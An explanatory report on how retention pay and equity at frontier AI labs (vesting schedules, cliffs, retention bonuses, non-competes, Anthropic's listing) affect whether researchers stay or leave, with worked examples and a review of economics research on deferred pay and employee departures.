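# Golden handcuffs at AI labs: how retention pay and equity affect whether researchers stay, leave or speak out

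## How does an AI lab's pay depend on staying?

Golden handcuffs are pay that an employee loses by leaving before a set date, such as deferred bonuses, some pensions and company shares earned over time. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), rely mostly on shares. Their researchers draw a salary, but a large part of their pay is equity that they receive month by month for as long as they stay.

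Many employers pay this way, and it usually matters only to their employees and competitors. At AI labs it also matters because some employees are hired to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the lab's own systems. These safety staff hold the same sort of equity as their colleagues. They may forfeit much of it if they resign in protest, and if they stay and report something alarming, the report could lower its value. Interpreting the evidence on whether the money changes anyone's behaviour requires knowing what an employee gives up by leaving, which takes some vocabulary and one short formula to explain.

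### The instruments

*How Are Employee Stock Options and RSUs Different?* (Holden, 2023) defines a stock option as a right to buy company stock at a certain price by a certain date. The company sets that price, called the exercise price, when it grants the option. If the exercise price is $10 and the share later trades at $50, the option is worth about $40. If the share falls to $8, the holder has no reason to use the option. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share on a future date. The holder doesn't have to buy the share, so an RSU keeps some value as long as the share does.

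The difference between options and shares matters less at a company whose share price has risen enormously, because an option with an exercise price far below the share price behaves almost exactly like a share. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89 in mid-2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its shares listed on Nasdaq that November at $83, as Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported.

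OpenAI formerly gave employees profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on the company's future profits rather than shares in it. Raines explains in *OpenAI isn't selling equity* that employees did not have to buy their PPUs, that the units vested evenly over four years, and that OpenAI valued them in job offers at the latest price investors had paid employees for them. If OpenAI never made a profit and the holder never found a buyer, the units were worth nothing. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that all the company's equity holders have owned the same type of traditional stock since its reorganisation in October 2025.

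Employees do not own options or RSUs when they are granted. The grant vests, or becomes theirs, in stages, and IFRScommunity's *Share-based Payment (IFRS 2)* defines vesting as the point when the entitlement no longer depends on any condition. The most common condition is time in the job. NerdWallet's *Restricted Stock Units (RSUs)* describes a typical schedule in which a quarter of the shares vest each year for four years, and adds that a private company may impose a further condition, such as a stock market listing. Most of Anthropic's RSUs required both four years of service and a listing, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reported from the company's filing. An employee who had served long enough for half of such a grant therefore had no shares from it until the company went public.

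Many grants also have a cliff, an initial period during which nothing vests. It usually lasts a year, and then a quarter of the grant vests at once, so someone who resigns in month eleven leaves with no equity. Companies do this to avoid giving stock to people who quit quickly or turn out to be bad hires, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires*. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, says technology startups have for decades used the cliff to retain employees. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months and then removed it, so new employees there start earning shares immediately. Without a cliff, employees have no single date to wait for in their first year, but they still have to stay to receive the rest of the grant.

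The unvested part of a grant shrinks over time, so an employee three and a half years into a four-year grant would forfeit little of it by leaving. Employers therefore make further grants, often called refreshers, each with its own vesting schedule. A researcher who has been at a company for several years may hold four or five overlapping grants and never reach a date when all of them have vested.

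A retention bonus works similarly over a shorter time. To keep the money, the employee must stay until a given date. Some employers pay the bonus on that date. Others pay it at the start and add a repayment clause, which requires an employee who leaves early to return the money, either in full or in proportion to the months remaining. A repayment clause can be more awkward for the employee, who may have already spent the money.

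Under a paid non-compete, known in Britain as garden leave, a researcher who leaves keeps drawing a salary but cannot start work for a competitor for some months. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes terms of a full year for some senior researchers at Google DeepMind. Garden leave delays the next job rather than taking anything away from the leaver directly. One former employee complained that few companies want to sign somebody who can only begin in a year.

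### What a leaver keeps

Press reports tend to give one figure for an employee's stake in a lab. That figure can combine equity in three situations, which tie the holder to the company in different ways.

Employees lose their unvested equity if they leave, which ties them to the job. It normally vests only if they stay longer. Opportunities to sell shares don't help, because employees can't sell equity before it vests.

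Vested equity normally stays with an employee who leaves, but it may be impossible to sell. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before listing, says that its main class of stock had no public market before the offering. Owners of such shares have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, usually a tender offer, in which holders may sell some of their shares to investors or to the company itself. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, describe one in which investors bought profit units from OpenAI's staff. In a later sale, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered $210 a share, and Fortune (2024) reported that current and former employees could take part only with restricted stock units (RSUs) issued more than two years earlier.

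A former employee who owns their shares outright may still need the company's cooperation to sell any of them. What they receive depends on the share price and on the company's rules about who may sell and when, which gives them some reason to stay on good terms. Many option agreements also give people who leave only a few months to pay the exercise price, after which even vested options lapse. For somebody with a large block of options, a high exercise price and no way to sell the shares, that deadline can be as strong a reason to stay as any vesting schedule.

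A listing creates a public market for a company's shares, but employees and early investors usually sign a lock-up, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* defines as an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed period after the listing. The lock-up is meant to stop insiders from selling in a rush and pushing the price down. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, with different dates for employees, large investors and founders. Vested shares under a lock-up still cannot be sold, but the holder can see their market price and knows the date when selling will be allowed.

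Equity ties people to a company least when they can sell it. They are in roughly the same position as outside investors, wanting the price to rise but free to sell and have no further stake in the company. Current employees are a partial exception, because companies restrict when staff may trade. Mint reports that after the first selling windows, most Anthropic employees will have to schedule their sales in writing well ahead.

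IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting the exercise prices, and that $50.1 billion of this was in options already vested and exercisable. About half of that wealth therefore did not depend on anyone staying, though none of it had a public market at the time. The totals don't show how the options were spread among employees, and a recent recruit would have had a far larger share of their equity still unvested than an early employee.

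### What leaving costs

The loss on leaving, on any given day, is

L = P × U + B − M

where P is the share price, U the number of unvested shares, B any bonus that the leaver would lose or have to repay, and M whatever the next employer pays to replace the loss. The name for M is a make-whole grant. (For options, P is the share price less the exercise price.) Vested equity does not appear, since the leaver takes it along. The formula also ignores tax, which can be heavy: Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide, warns that OpenAI's newer RSUs may count as ordinary income once a sale becomes possible, often with a compulsory sale of some shares to cover the bill.

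A hypothetical researcher receives 40,000 shares when the price is $100. The grant is worth $4 million that day and vests over 48 months, at about 833 shares a month. Eighteen months later, the price is $300, and the researcher has 15,000 vested shares worth $4.5 million and 25,000 unvested shares worth $7.5 million. The researcher has no retention bonus, so B is zero.

A rival lab offers a job with a make-whole grant of $6 million, which cuts the loss on leaving from $7.5 million to $1.5 million. A university also offers a job, but without a make-whole grant, because universities have no shares to give and could not afford to pay one in cash. The loss on leaving for the university is therefore the full $7.5 million. A $1 million bonus with a repayment clause would add $1 million to both losses.

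The same researcher with the same contract loses five times as much by going to the university as by going to the rival. The employers most able to pay M are other companies with valuable shares and an urgent need for the same people. A charity, a government agency or an academic department can seldom pay anything similar. Golden handcuffs should therefore do less to stop researchers moving between labs than to stop them leaving the industry, which matters for their independence. The rival's make-whole grant will usually vest over several years too, so a researcher who takes it would again forfeit pay by leaving early.

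### Pay for work not yet done

L overstates how strongly the shares tie a researcher to the lab, because it counts the $7.5 million as money the researcher already owns and would lose by resigning. The 25,000 unvested shares are pay for the next 30 months of work. A researcher who leaves gives up that pay but can spend those months working for another employer.

Accountants see it the same way. The IFRS Foundation (2019), whose accounting standards companies use in most countries outside the United States, defines vesting conditions as those that determine whether the company receives the services that entitle the employee to the shares. Grant Thornton's *Classification of share-based payment transactions and vesting conditions* explains that a company therefore books the cost of the shares as it receives those services. American rules follow the same general principle. NDTV Profit reports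 from Anthropic's filing that the company would have booked $2.9 billion at once for its RSUs if it had listed on 30 June 2026. Another $23.7 billion remained to be booked as employees did the work, over about 2.1 years on average.

The better measure of the tie is the difference between the total pay a researcher can expect from staying and from leaving over the same period. For the invented researcher, suppose the lab and the rival both pay a salary of $500,000 a year and the university pays $200,000. The rival also gives the ordinary grant it would give any recruit, worth $1 million a year. Finally, suppose the make-whole grant vests in full within the 30 months and share prices don't change.

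| Pay over the next 30 months | Stay | Move to the rival | Move to the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1.25m | $1.25m | $0.5m |
| Unvested part of the existing grant | $7.5m | none | none |
| Make-whole grant | none | $6m | none |
| New employer's ordinary grant | none | $2.5m | none |
| Total | $8.75m | $9.75m | $0.5m |
| Loss on leaving (L) | | $1.5m | $7.5m |
| Gap (staying minus leaving) | | −$1m | $8.25m |

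The researcher gains $1 million by moving to the rival. The formula shows a $1.5 million loss because L leaves out what the rival pays for the new work. A year of garden leave on salary alone would eliminate that gain, since the rival's ordinary grant would start a year late.

If the researcher leaves for a university, the gap is slightly bigger than L because the university's salary is lower. But the researcher would be turning down two and a half years of extraordinarily well-paid work, as a banker does who leaves to teach, rather than paying a $7.5 million fine. People may well still feel it as a loss, particularly if they have watched the figure grow on a screen, and that feeling could matter as much to their decision as the amount itself.

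The expected pay from staying also depends on the researcher's own forecasts. A researcher who thinks the shares will halve in value should count the unvested part at $3.75 million. Someone who fears dismissal should count it lower still, and someone who can rely on a refresher grant next spring should add that to the expected pay from staying.

### What a rising share price does

If the share price had stayed at $100, the unvested shares would be worth $2.5 million and the gap between the lab and the university would be $3.25 million. At $300, the gap is $8.25 million. The extra $5 million comes entirely from the $200 rise in the price of each of the 25,000 shares. The employer promised shares worth $1 million a year and now delivers shares worth $3 million a year, without having offered a raise. A rival that could once have replaced the unvested shares for $2.5 million would now have to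 pay $7.5 million.

The vested shares have also tripled in value, but the researcher keeps that gain whether they stay or leave, so it doesn't add to what they would give up by leaving. It may even make leaving easier, because someone with $4.5 million in shares they can sell has less need of the next $7.5 million.

Vesting reduces what the researcher would lose by leaving, unless the share price rises fast enough to offset it. At month 18, the researcher's unvested holding shrinks by about a thirtieth each month, so the price has to rise about 3.4% a month to keep the holding's value from falling. By month 36, only 10,000 unvested shares remain, and the price would have to reach $750 for them to be worth $7.5 million. Refresher grants add unvested shares, but at the current price, so $3 million buys 30,000 shares at $100 and only 10,000 at $300. A drop in the share price also leaves the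 researcher with less to lose by leaving. Options granted near the peak may become worthless, and the employer then has to decide whether to pay again to keep the researcher.

Two colleagues can therefore face very different costs of leaving because they started at different times. Someone who joins at month 18 with the same $4 million grant gets 13,333 shares at $300. If the price holds, that person will earn $1 million a year from them, against $3 million for the researcher who joined when the price was $100.

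## What have the labs offered to keep researchers?

An outsider would need the size and date of every grant to work out what a particular researcher would lose by leaving, and labs rarely publish either. Anthropic has disclosed the most, in the *Form S-1* (2026) it filed on 26 October, because American law requires a company to describe its employees' equity before selling shares to the public. Most of the form's figures are totals for the whole workforce. Meta and Google have been listed for years, but they report stock pay for all employees together, and AI researchers account for a small part of the total.

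Individual offers usually become public through anonymous sources in the press, and occasionally through executives at rival companies, who may have a motive to exaggerate. The offers also go to very few people. In 2025 Reuters spoke to a dozen people involved in recruiting AI researchers, and estimates of the size of this elite group ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand. Figures for that group are a poor guide to what other employees receive.

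### OpenAI and Meta

Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had made counter-offers to a few top researchers interested in joining Safe Superintelligence, the company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Each was offered a $2 million retention bonus and at least $20 million in additional equity to stay. Some had to stay only one more year to get the whole bonus. Researchers with offers from Eleven Labs, another AI company, received at least $1 million to stay, according to two people. OpenAI declined to comment.

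The bonus was the smaller part of these packages. Reuters gives no vesting schedule for the extra equity, but if $20 million vested evenly over four years, a researcher who stayed at OpenAI for the one year required for the $2 million bonus would also receive $5 million in shares. Leaving then would mean giving up the other $15 million in shares, which would still be unvested.

OpenAI made counter-offers to people who had shown an interest in leaving, which gave colleagues who wanted a raise a reason to get outside offers too. An employer can avoid this by paying people more before they start looking, but that costs more because some of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway.

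OpenAI had more reason to try to keep its researchers by the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new AI laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Meta employees that only a few people in senior roles had received offers that large, and that the offers were not simple signing bonuses. The two accounts are compatible if Altman was describing the total value of a few packages, mostly in stock that would take years to vest. The New York Times later reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, including up to $100 million in the first year.

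Meta offered these packages to recruit researchers, but spreading the pay over four years also gives them a reason to stay. Split evenly, $250 million would come to $62.5 million a year, leaving $187.5 million to earn after the first year. If Meta paid $100 million in the first year, only $150 million would be left. Meta's shares are also publicly traded, which makes its offers easier to value than a private lab's.

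In August 2025 Altman told OpenAI's staff that some technical employees would receive a one-time award, and cited movement in the market as a reason. The Verge reported that the award would go to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of the workforce, including some who worked on safety. The most sought-after researchers would get several million dollars, and engineers would typically get hundreds of thousands. OpenAI would pay in quarterly instalments over two years, so a researcher with a $4 million award would receive $500,000 a quarter and would presumably give up $2 million by leaving after one year.

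About two-thirds of OpenAI's employees reportedly got nothing from the award, and the amounts varied widely among the rest. That doesn't fit a claim that spread on social media that month, that OpenAI was giving every employee, including new graduates, $1.5 million over two years. For a workforce of about 3,000, that would have cost OpenAI $4.5 billion.

The claim may have lasted because a similar, better-supported number appeared later. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay that year averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, citing figures the company had shown investors. That is about $6 billion in total, but it includes all stock pay, most of which was unrelated to the August award.

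An average like this can be far above what most people receive. Top OpenAI researchers regularly get more than $10 million a year, according to Reuters' sources. The number of such packages isn't public, but if 300 people received $10 million each in stock, they would account for half of the $6 billion, and the other 3,700 would average about $810,000. Even that average would be high for the technology industry. Comprehensive.io, which tracks pay, put the average for top engineers at big technology companies at $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in equity.

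### Why OpenAI dropped its cliff

OpenAI was phasing out its vesting cliff over the same period. In April 2025 it cut the time new employees had to wait before their equity began to vest from twelve months to six, and that December it told staff it was removing the cliff altogether. xAI had made a similar change earlier that year. OpenAI made these changes while spending millions on retention bonuses, even though the cliff also gave employees a reason to stay.

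The two policies affect different employees. A twelve-month vesting cliff only affects people in their first year at a company, and most of the researchers OpenAI was trying to keep from rivals had already passed theirs. A bonus can go to exactly the people the company fears losing, however long they have worked there.

A cliff affects recruits before they sign, because it lowers the value of the offer. Suppose a lab offers $1.2 million in shares a year, vesting at $100,000 a month. A recruit who loses the job after nine months would leave with $900,000 in shares if there were no cliff, but with none under a twelve-month cliff. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of this should value the offer with the cliff about $90,000 lower, and a cautious person would take off more. The risk is larger for a researcher who would have to give up a job at another lab, where their shares vest every month,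 for a year in which nothing vests.

Fidji Simo, then the head of OpenAI's applications business, similarly told staff that the change was meant to let new employees take risks without worrying that the company might dismiss them before their first shares vested.

A vesting cliff that helps retain existing staff can also deter recruits, who know it will apply to them. A lab could keep its cliff and offer larger grants to compensate, but it would then be paying every recruit more for a rule that only helps retain them for their first year. Without a cliff, though, a new researcher who gets a better offer in month four can leave with four months of shares, and the company has less protection against hiring mistakes. OpenAI seems to have judged in 2025 that it had more to lose from recruits turning it down than from recruits leaving early.

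### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has offered top researchers packages worth $20 million a year, according to Reuters' sources. It has also given AI researchers equity outside the usual annual cycle, which lets a manager respond to a rival's offer in days rather than months, and shortened the vesting period for some stock packages from four years to three. Google declined to comment.

Shorter vesting pays out the same grant faster. If the share price doesn't change, a $12 million grant pays $3 million a year over four years or $4 million a year over three. After two years, a researcher on the three-year schedule has $4 million left to earn, compared with $6 million on the four-year schedule. The shorter schedule gives the researcher more reason to stay for a third year but none to stay for a fourth, so the company has to make another grant sooner.

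Google DeepMind also uses paid non-competes in Britain, where it has its headquarters. They last six months for some staff and twelve for some senior researchers. California law voids nearly all such agreements, so labs based there can't use them on most of their researchers and rely on money instead.

A non-compete can cost a researcher as much as forfeiting a large unvested grant. If a rival offers $20 million a year, mostly in stock, a researcher who has to wait twelve months on their old salary loses nearly $20 million.

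Unvested equity mainly discourages researchers from leaving the industry, because employers outside it rarely offer make-whole grants to replace what they forfeit. A non-compete delays moves to rival labs but shouldn't affect somebody who leaves to teach. A senior researcher in London with a non-compete and a large unvested grant therefore faces obstacles to both kinds of move. Recruits can learn about non-competes in advance, and those with other offers may prefer a lab in California, where non-competes are generally unenforceable.

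### Anthropic's totals

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 by 30 September 2026, and it pays them largely in options and RSUs. It disclosed $98.2 billion of option gains as of 30 June, of which $50.1 billion had vested and employees still had to earn about $48.1 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that the total had risen to $119 billion by 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested.

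The unvested part therefore fell slightly, to about $46 billion, while the total rose by more than $20 billion, so the unvested share dropped from 49% to 39%. New grants, departures and the exercise of options also affect these figures, so vesting can't explain the whole change. But employees seem to have earned their options about as fast as the rising share price added value to their unvested ones.

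Accountants call these gains the options' intrinsic value. For unvested options, it is close to the total that holders would give up if they all left that day. Intrinsic value excludes RSUs, which had become the larger part of what employees still had to earn. On 30 September, Anthropic had 1.77 billion shares under option and another 1.03 billion promised as RSUs, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026). Those RSUs, worth about $85 billion at the listing price of $83, were still unearned because employees would not have met the service condition by 19 November.

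That is far more than the $23.7 billion of future RSU expense in the same filing. Some of the gap arises because the dates differ and Anthropic approved more grants after June. Most of it arises because a company values an RSU at the share price on the day of the grant and does not normally revise that value when the price rises. An RSU granted at $14 remains a $14 expense in the accounts even if the employee receives a share worth $83. The expense therefore shows roughly what the promises cost when Anthropic made them, but gives little indication of how much money would keep an employee there now.

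Anthropic expects to record that expense over about 2.1 years, but this is a weighted average across all the grants, not the time each employee has left. In June, an employee close to finishing a four-year vesting schedule might have had a few months left, and a new recruit nearly four years.

The annual expense is even less useful for comparing labs. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion of stock-based pay in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Neither figure includes any cost for its RSUs, because they required a listing that the company could not count on. A per-employee comparison of the 2025 figure with OpenAI's $1.5 million would therefore make Anthropic look much less generous than it was.

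After the listing, NDTV Profit calculated an average of nearly $44 million per employee by valuing all the options and RSUs at $83 each and dividing by 5,300 employees. It noted that this ignored the cost of exercising the options. The figure also includes vested options, which people keep when they leave. At the listing price, the unearned RSUs and the 39% of option gains that were unvested in September come to about $140 billion after subtracting exercise prices, or $26 million per employee. That is closer to what an employee would give up by leaving, although it is still an average across founders, researchers and office staff.

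Two firms have tried to estimate how the wealth is spread. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that 598 employees, not counting the founders, have at least $100 million in equity. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Both estimates come from models built on public information, and Reuters could not verify either. Sacra's count also leaves out recent hires with large grants but few vested shares.

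### One executive's options

The filing does give details for a few executives. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts the reported 2025 pay of Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, at $720,250, almost all of it salary. That figure can mislead because Anthropic gave him no new equity that year, but he had received 14 million options when he joined in 2024, with an exercise price of $1.30. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three.

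At the end of 2025, 8,166,670 of those options were still unvested. Anthropic's shares were then worth $17.66, so resigning would have cost him about $134 million, more than 180 times his reported pay for the year. If vesting continued on schedule, he had about 5.25 million unvested options at the end of October 2026. At the $83 listing price, they were worth about $429 million, more than three times the 2025 figure, even though he had over a third fewer of them.

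Rao's grant was exceptionally large, but the same arithmetic applies to much smaller grants. Reuters reported that Anthropic options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents. In May 2024 the company advertised an administrative job managing calendars and expense claims, with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, and told applicants that equity would be a major part of their pay. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that early staff in very junior jobs should do better than senior people who joined just before the listing.

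The table uses share prices from Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) to estimate how much the starting date mattered. It takes a hypothetical grant worth $1 million at each price and shows what the same number of shares would be worth at $83 each.

| Date of grant | Share price | Shares in a $1m grant | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $5.61 | 178,000 | $14.8m |
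| September 2025 | $14.10 | 71,000 | $5.9m |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | 39,000 | $3.2m |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | 17,000 | $1.4m |
| September 2026 | $71.43 | 14,000 | $1.2m |

Investors paid the first four prices, and the last is Protos' estimate of the board's own valuation. Employees often did better than the table suggests, because companies usually value ordinary shares below the price investors pay for theirs. Anthropic set an exercise price of $2.38 for options it granted in June 2025, three months after investors paid $5.61.

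An Anthropic employee who received a $1 million equity grant in March 2025 gained nearly $14 million as the share price rose, though only the part still unvested gave them a reason to stay. Even so, the rise could easily do more to keep an employee than the $2 million bonuses OpenAI offered its most sought-after researchers. Anthropic didn't have to negotiate these gains with anyone, but it also couldn't direct them to the people it most wanted to keep, because everyone with an early grant benefited.

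Anthropic's donation match makes unvested shares more valuable to employees who plan to give their wealth away. When employees donate vested shares to charity, the company may match them with non-voting shares. The match is one for one for staff who received their offers on or after 17 May 2024. An employee who intends to donate everything can therefore count each month's vesting as worth up to twice as much to the charity, which may give even someone with no interest in getting rich a financial reason to stay. The match for donations made in August 2026 cost Anthropic about $2 billion.

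New grants have continued at much higher prices. According to Protos, the board approved about 91 million RSUs after 30 June 2026, worth $5.8 billion at the time, or roughly $64 each. Marcelo Ballve, Sacra's head of research, told Reuters that Anthropic would probably reserve upfront equity for top recruits once it went public. If he is right, many new hires will have much less to lose by leaving than colleagues in the same job who joined in 2024.

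## Does pay that depends on staying hold employees in other firms?

Anthropic staff who joined in 2024 have far more to lose by leaving than colleagues who joined in 2026, but that doesn't prove the potential loss keeps them there. Economists have tested whether deferred pay keeps people at other kinds of companies, where better data exist. They have also studied why employers defer pay, and their answers help predict where it will persuade people to stay.

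### Paying less now and more later

The economist Edward Lazear gave an influential answer in papers of 1979 and 1981, though he was mainly interested in effort. Employers often can't tell how hard somebody is working. In Lazear's theory, the employer therefore pays people less than their work is worth when they are new, and more than it is worth once they have been there for years. Anyone caught slacking loses the job and the well-paid later years. The low early pay works like a deposit, which workers get back by working hard and staying.

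Suppose a worker produces $100,000 of value a year for four years, and any ordinary employer would pay that amount. An employer following Lazear's scheme pays $70,000, then $90,000, $110,000 and $130,000. The total is $400,000 either way. After two years, the worker has received $160,000 for work worth $200,000. Over the next two years, the worker would earn $240,000 by staying and $200,000 by moving to another employer, so leaving would cost $40,000.

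The scheme can also keep people where they are less useful. Suppose another company could make better use of this worker and offered $110,000 a year. The worker would turn it down, because it would pay $220,000 over the two years and the current employer would pay $240,000. The current employer would then be paying $240,000 for work worth $200,000. The worker and the current employer would both gain if the worker left with a severance payment of between $20,000 and $40,000, and Lazear argued that severance pay could remove much of this distortion.

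The worker also has to trust the employer not to dismiss them in year three, just as they become expensive. A written vesting schedule only partly solves that problem, because dismissed employees normally lose their unvested shares too.

A standard AI lab grant doesn't start out following Lazear's pattern, because the same number of shares vests each month. It comes to resemble the pattern if the share price rises, as it did for the hypothetical researcher, whose pay rose steeply even though nobody had planned it.

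### Why pay in shares?

Deferred cash would also give people a reason to stay, and it would be safer for them than shares. Most employees dislike risk, so they value volatile shares at less than the shares cost the employer. The usual justification for the extra cost, that shares motivate people to make the company more valuable, makes little sense for most of the workforce. Chang (2001), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the example of a new recruit at a multibillion-dollar company who creates $1 million of value for shareholders but might earn less than a dollar from it through stock options.

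In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2004) calculated what it would take for options to be a sensible way to motivate middle managers. They used a survey from 2000 by the non-profit National Center for Employee Ownership, which covered companies that gave options to most of their staff. At one large company, a manager earning $90,000 a year had options on about a millionth of the firm. For those options to pay for themselves as motivation, they would have to lead the manager to produce an extra $63,500 a year through effort the manager would have made for about two cents. The manager would also need $22,600 a year to make up for the risk. An employer could surely get that effort more cheaply another way, so Oyer and Schaefer rejected motivation as the explanation.

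*Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004), by Paul Oyer, gives another reason for paying employees in shares. When an industry booms, rivals offer more, and an employer must either match their offers or replace the people who accept them, both of which are expensive. When the industry slumps, the employer would like to pay less, but salaries are hard to cut. Share prices across an industry tend to rise and fall with the same conditions, so unvested shares gain value at about the time rivals raise their offers and lose it when offers become scarce, without anyone having to renegotiate.

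Oyer and Schaefer compare $100,000 of deferred cash with options worth $100,000 when granted. In a boom, the cash may be too little to keep someone with a good outside offer, while the options will probably have risen well above $100,000. In a slump, the employer still owes all the cash, but the options may be worth far less, and few employees will have better offers elsewhere.

The argument depends on the employer's shares rising and falling with the outside offers each employee receives. Chang describes a web specialist at a financial company, whose outside offers depend on the technology industry. The company's shares would track those offers poorly, so the company might do better to pay a higher fixed salary.

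Oyer and Schaefer also estimated how much this automatic adjustment could be worth. A year after the grant, the manager at the large company would forfeit options worth about $191,000 by leaving if the industry had boomed, and about $60,000 if it had slumped. If employees were fairly tolerant of risk, options were the cheaper choice at 134 of the 216 companies, however little it cost to replace people. But that result holds only if market salaries swing by roughly $2,000 to $20,000 over a short period. Options are also harder to justify when employees are more cautious. At a small company paying managers $38,000, renegotiating with a manager or finding a new one would have to cost about $45,000 to justify the options, whereas personnel specialists put replacement costs at 25% to 50% of annual wages for some jobs.

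Data on 798 listed American companies fit the theory that companies grant options to keep employees better than the theory that they grant them to motivate employees. Broad option plans were more common in industries with volatile share prices. If the purpose were motivation, companies in those industries should have granted fewer options, because the risk would be harder for employees to bear. Once Oyer and Schaefer accounted for industry volatility, a company's own volatility made no significant difference. The data show which companies grant options, but not whether the recipients stay.

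### Equity attracts optimists

Paying in shares also affects who takes the job. Oyer and Schaefer asked when an employee would prefer a real company's mix of salary and options to a cash salary that cost the company the same. An employee who expected the shares to rise 10% a year would prefer the cash at three of the four companies they studied closely. One who expected 25% a year and didn't mind some risk would prefer the mix at 205 of the 216 companies in the sample. The employer can therefore hire the more optimistic employee for less than it would have to pay in cash.

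An employee who is optimistic about a company could in principle take cash and buy its shares. Oyer and Schaefer suggest that companies include equity in pay partly because employees can defer tax on options, and partly because people who believe in a company may work harder there or invest more in skills that only it needs. At a private AI lab, a simpler reason is that outsiders can rarely buy the shares.

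Optimism also changes what employees think they would lose by leaving. The hypothetical researcher would forfeit $7.5 million at the current share price. A colleague with the same unvested shares who expects the price to rise 25% a year would expect about $9.9 million from staying until they all vest. Employees who lose faith in the company's prospects think they have the least to lose by leaving, so a workforce with a lot of equity should gradually fill up with people who consider the shares a good investment.

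### Why simple comparisons mislead

Companies give more equity to people they fear losing, so comparing how often employees with more and less equity leave can give a badly wrong answer about whether equity keeps people. Suppose a company has 200 researchers and rivals are courting 100 of them. If the company did nothing, 30 of those 100 would leave within a year. It gives all 100 large grants, and only 15 leave. The other 100 researchers get no grants, and 5 leave. The researchers with large grants are three times as likely to leave as the others, even though the grants halved their departures.

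Rising companies lead to the opposite error. When a company's share price triples, so does the value of its employees' unvested equity. The company is probably also hiring, promoting people and funding more ambitious projects, and its name looks better on a CV. If fewer people leave than at a stagnant company, it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to equity, because these other changes may also have kept people there.

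In a 2015 draft of *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner note that earlier studies had found no relationship between executives' unvested equity and their departures. They suggest this may be because boards set longer vesting periods during booms, when executives also have more outside offers, or because the executives who least mind forfeiting equity join the companies with the longest vesting periods. A convincing test therefore needs a change in unvested equity that was unrelated to who was thinking of leaving.

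### When options vested early

FAS 123-R, an American accounting rule adopted in December 2004, provided such a change. It required companies to count stock options as an expense, including options granted years earlier that had not yet vested when the rule took effect. Companies could avoid the expense on these older options by making them vest immediately, and 723 did. The final version of *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) used these early vestings to study what happened when chief executives suddenly had less to lose by leaving. On average, their options vested 19 months sooner. A chief executive who left could keep an extra $0.8 million of options, about as much as they received in equity each year.

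The companies that took this step may still have differed from those that didn't. A company short of cash, for example, might have been both keener to protect its reported profits and more likely to lose executives. The researchers dealt with this by using the deadline, which depended on when a company's financial year ended. Companies with years ending between June and December had to act in 2005, and those with years ending between January and May could act in 2006. The companies had chosen their year-ends long before the rule existed.

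Before the rule, departure rates were similar in the two groups. They then rose sharply at companies that had let options vest early in 2005, and a year later at those that had done so in 2006. The researchers estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options vesting early, roughly a typical difference between companies, raised the voluntary departure rate from 5% to 21.2% among chief executives and from 8.8% to 21.3% among a broader group of top executives. The effect was larger for chief executives who would otherwise have waited longest for their options to vest and for those whose unvested options were worth more.

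Retirements and dismissals don't seem to explain the increase. According to the draft, departures also rose among chief executives who were young or ran very successful companies, but not among outside directors, who had little unvested equity for the change to release.

When executives left companies that had brought vesting forward, share prices fell by an average of 1.5% over the three days around the announcement, a loss of about $29 million. Companies that had lost executives later paid the remaining ones 11% more, and new chief executives 32% more, than similar companies that had lost none.

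This is strong evidence that unvested equity can hold people, but the jump to 21% probably overstates its lasting effect. Ending the wait for everyone at once would release several years' worth of people who already wanted to leave. In the draft, departures at the companies that brought vesting forward in 2005 fell again a year later, which is consistent with many of those people having left. According to the draft, the estimate applies to companies whose decision depended on the deadline, and may not hold for those that would never have brought vesting forward.

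### Equity mostly delays departures

Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (*The option to quit*, 2018) studied ordinary employees at companies that made large option grants to much of their workforce. Staff turnover fell after the grant, then rose in the third year after the grant year by about as much as it had fallen in total over the previous three years. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the researchers link the fall to the vesting period and conclude that the grants delay departures.

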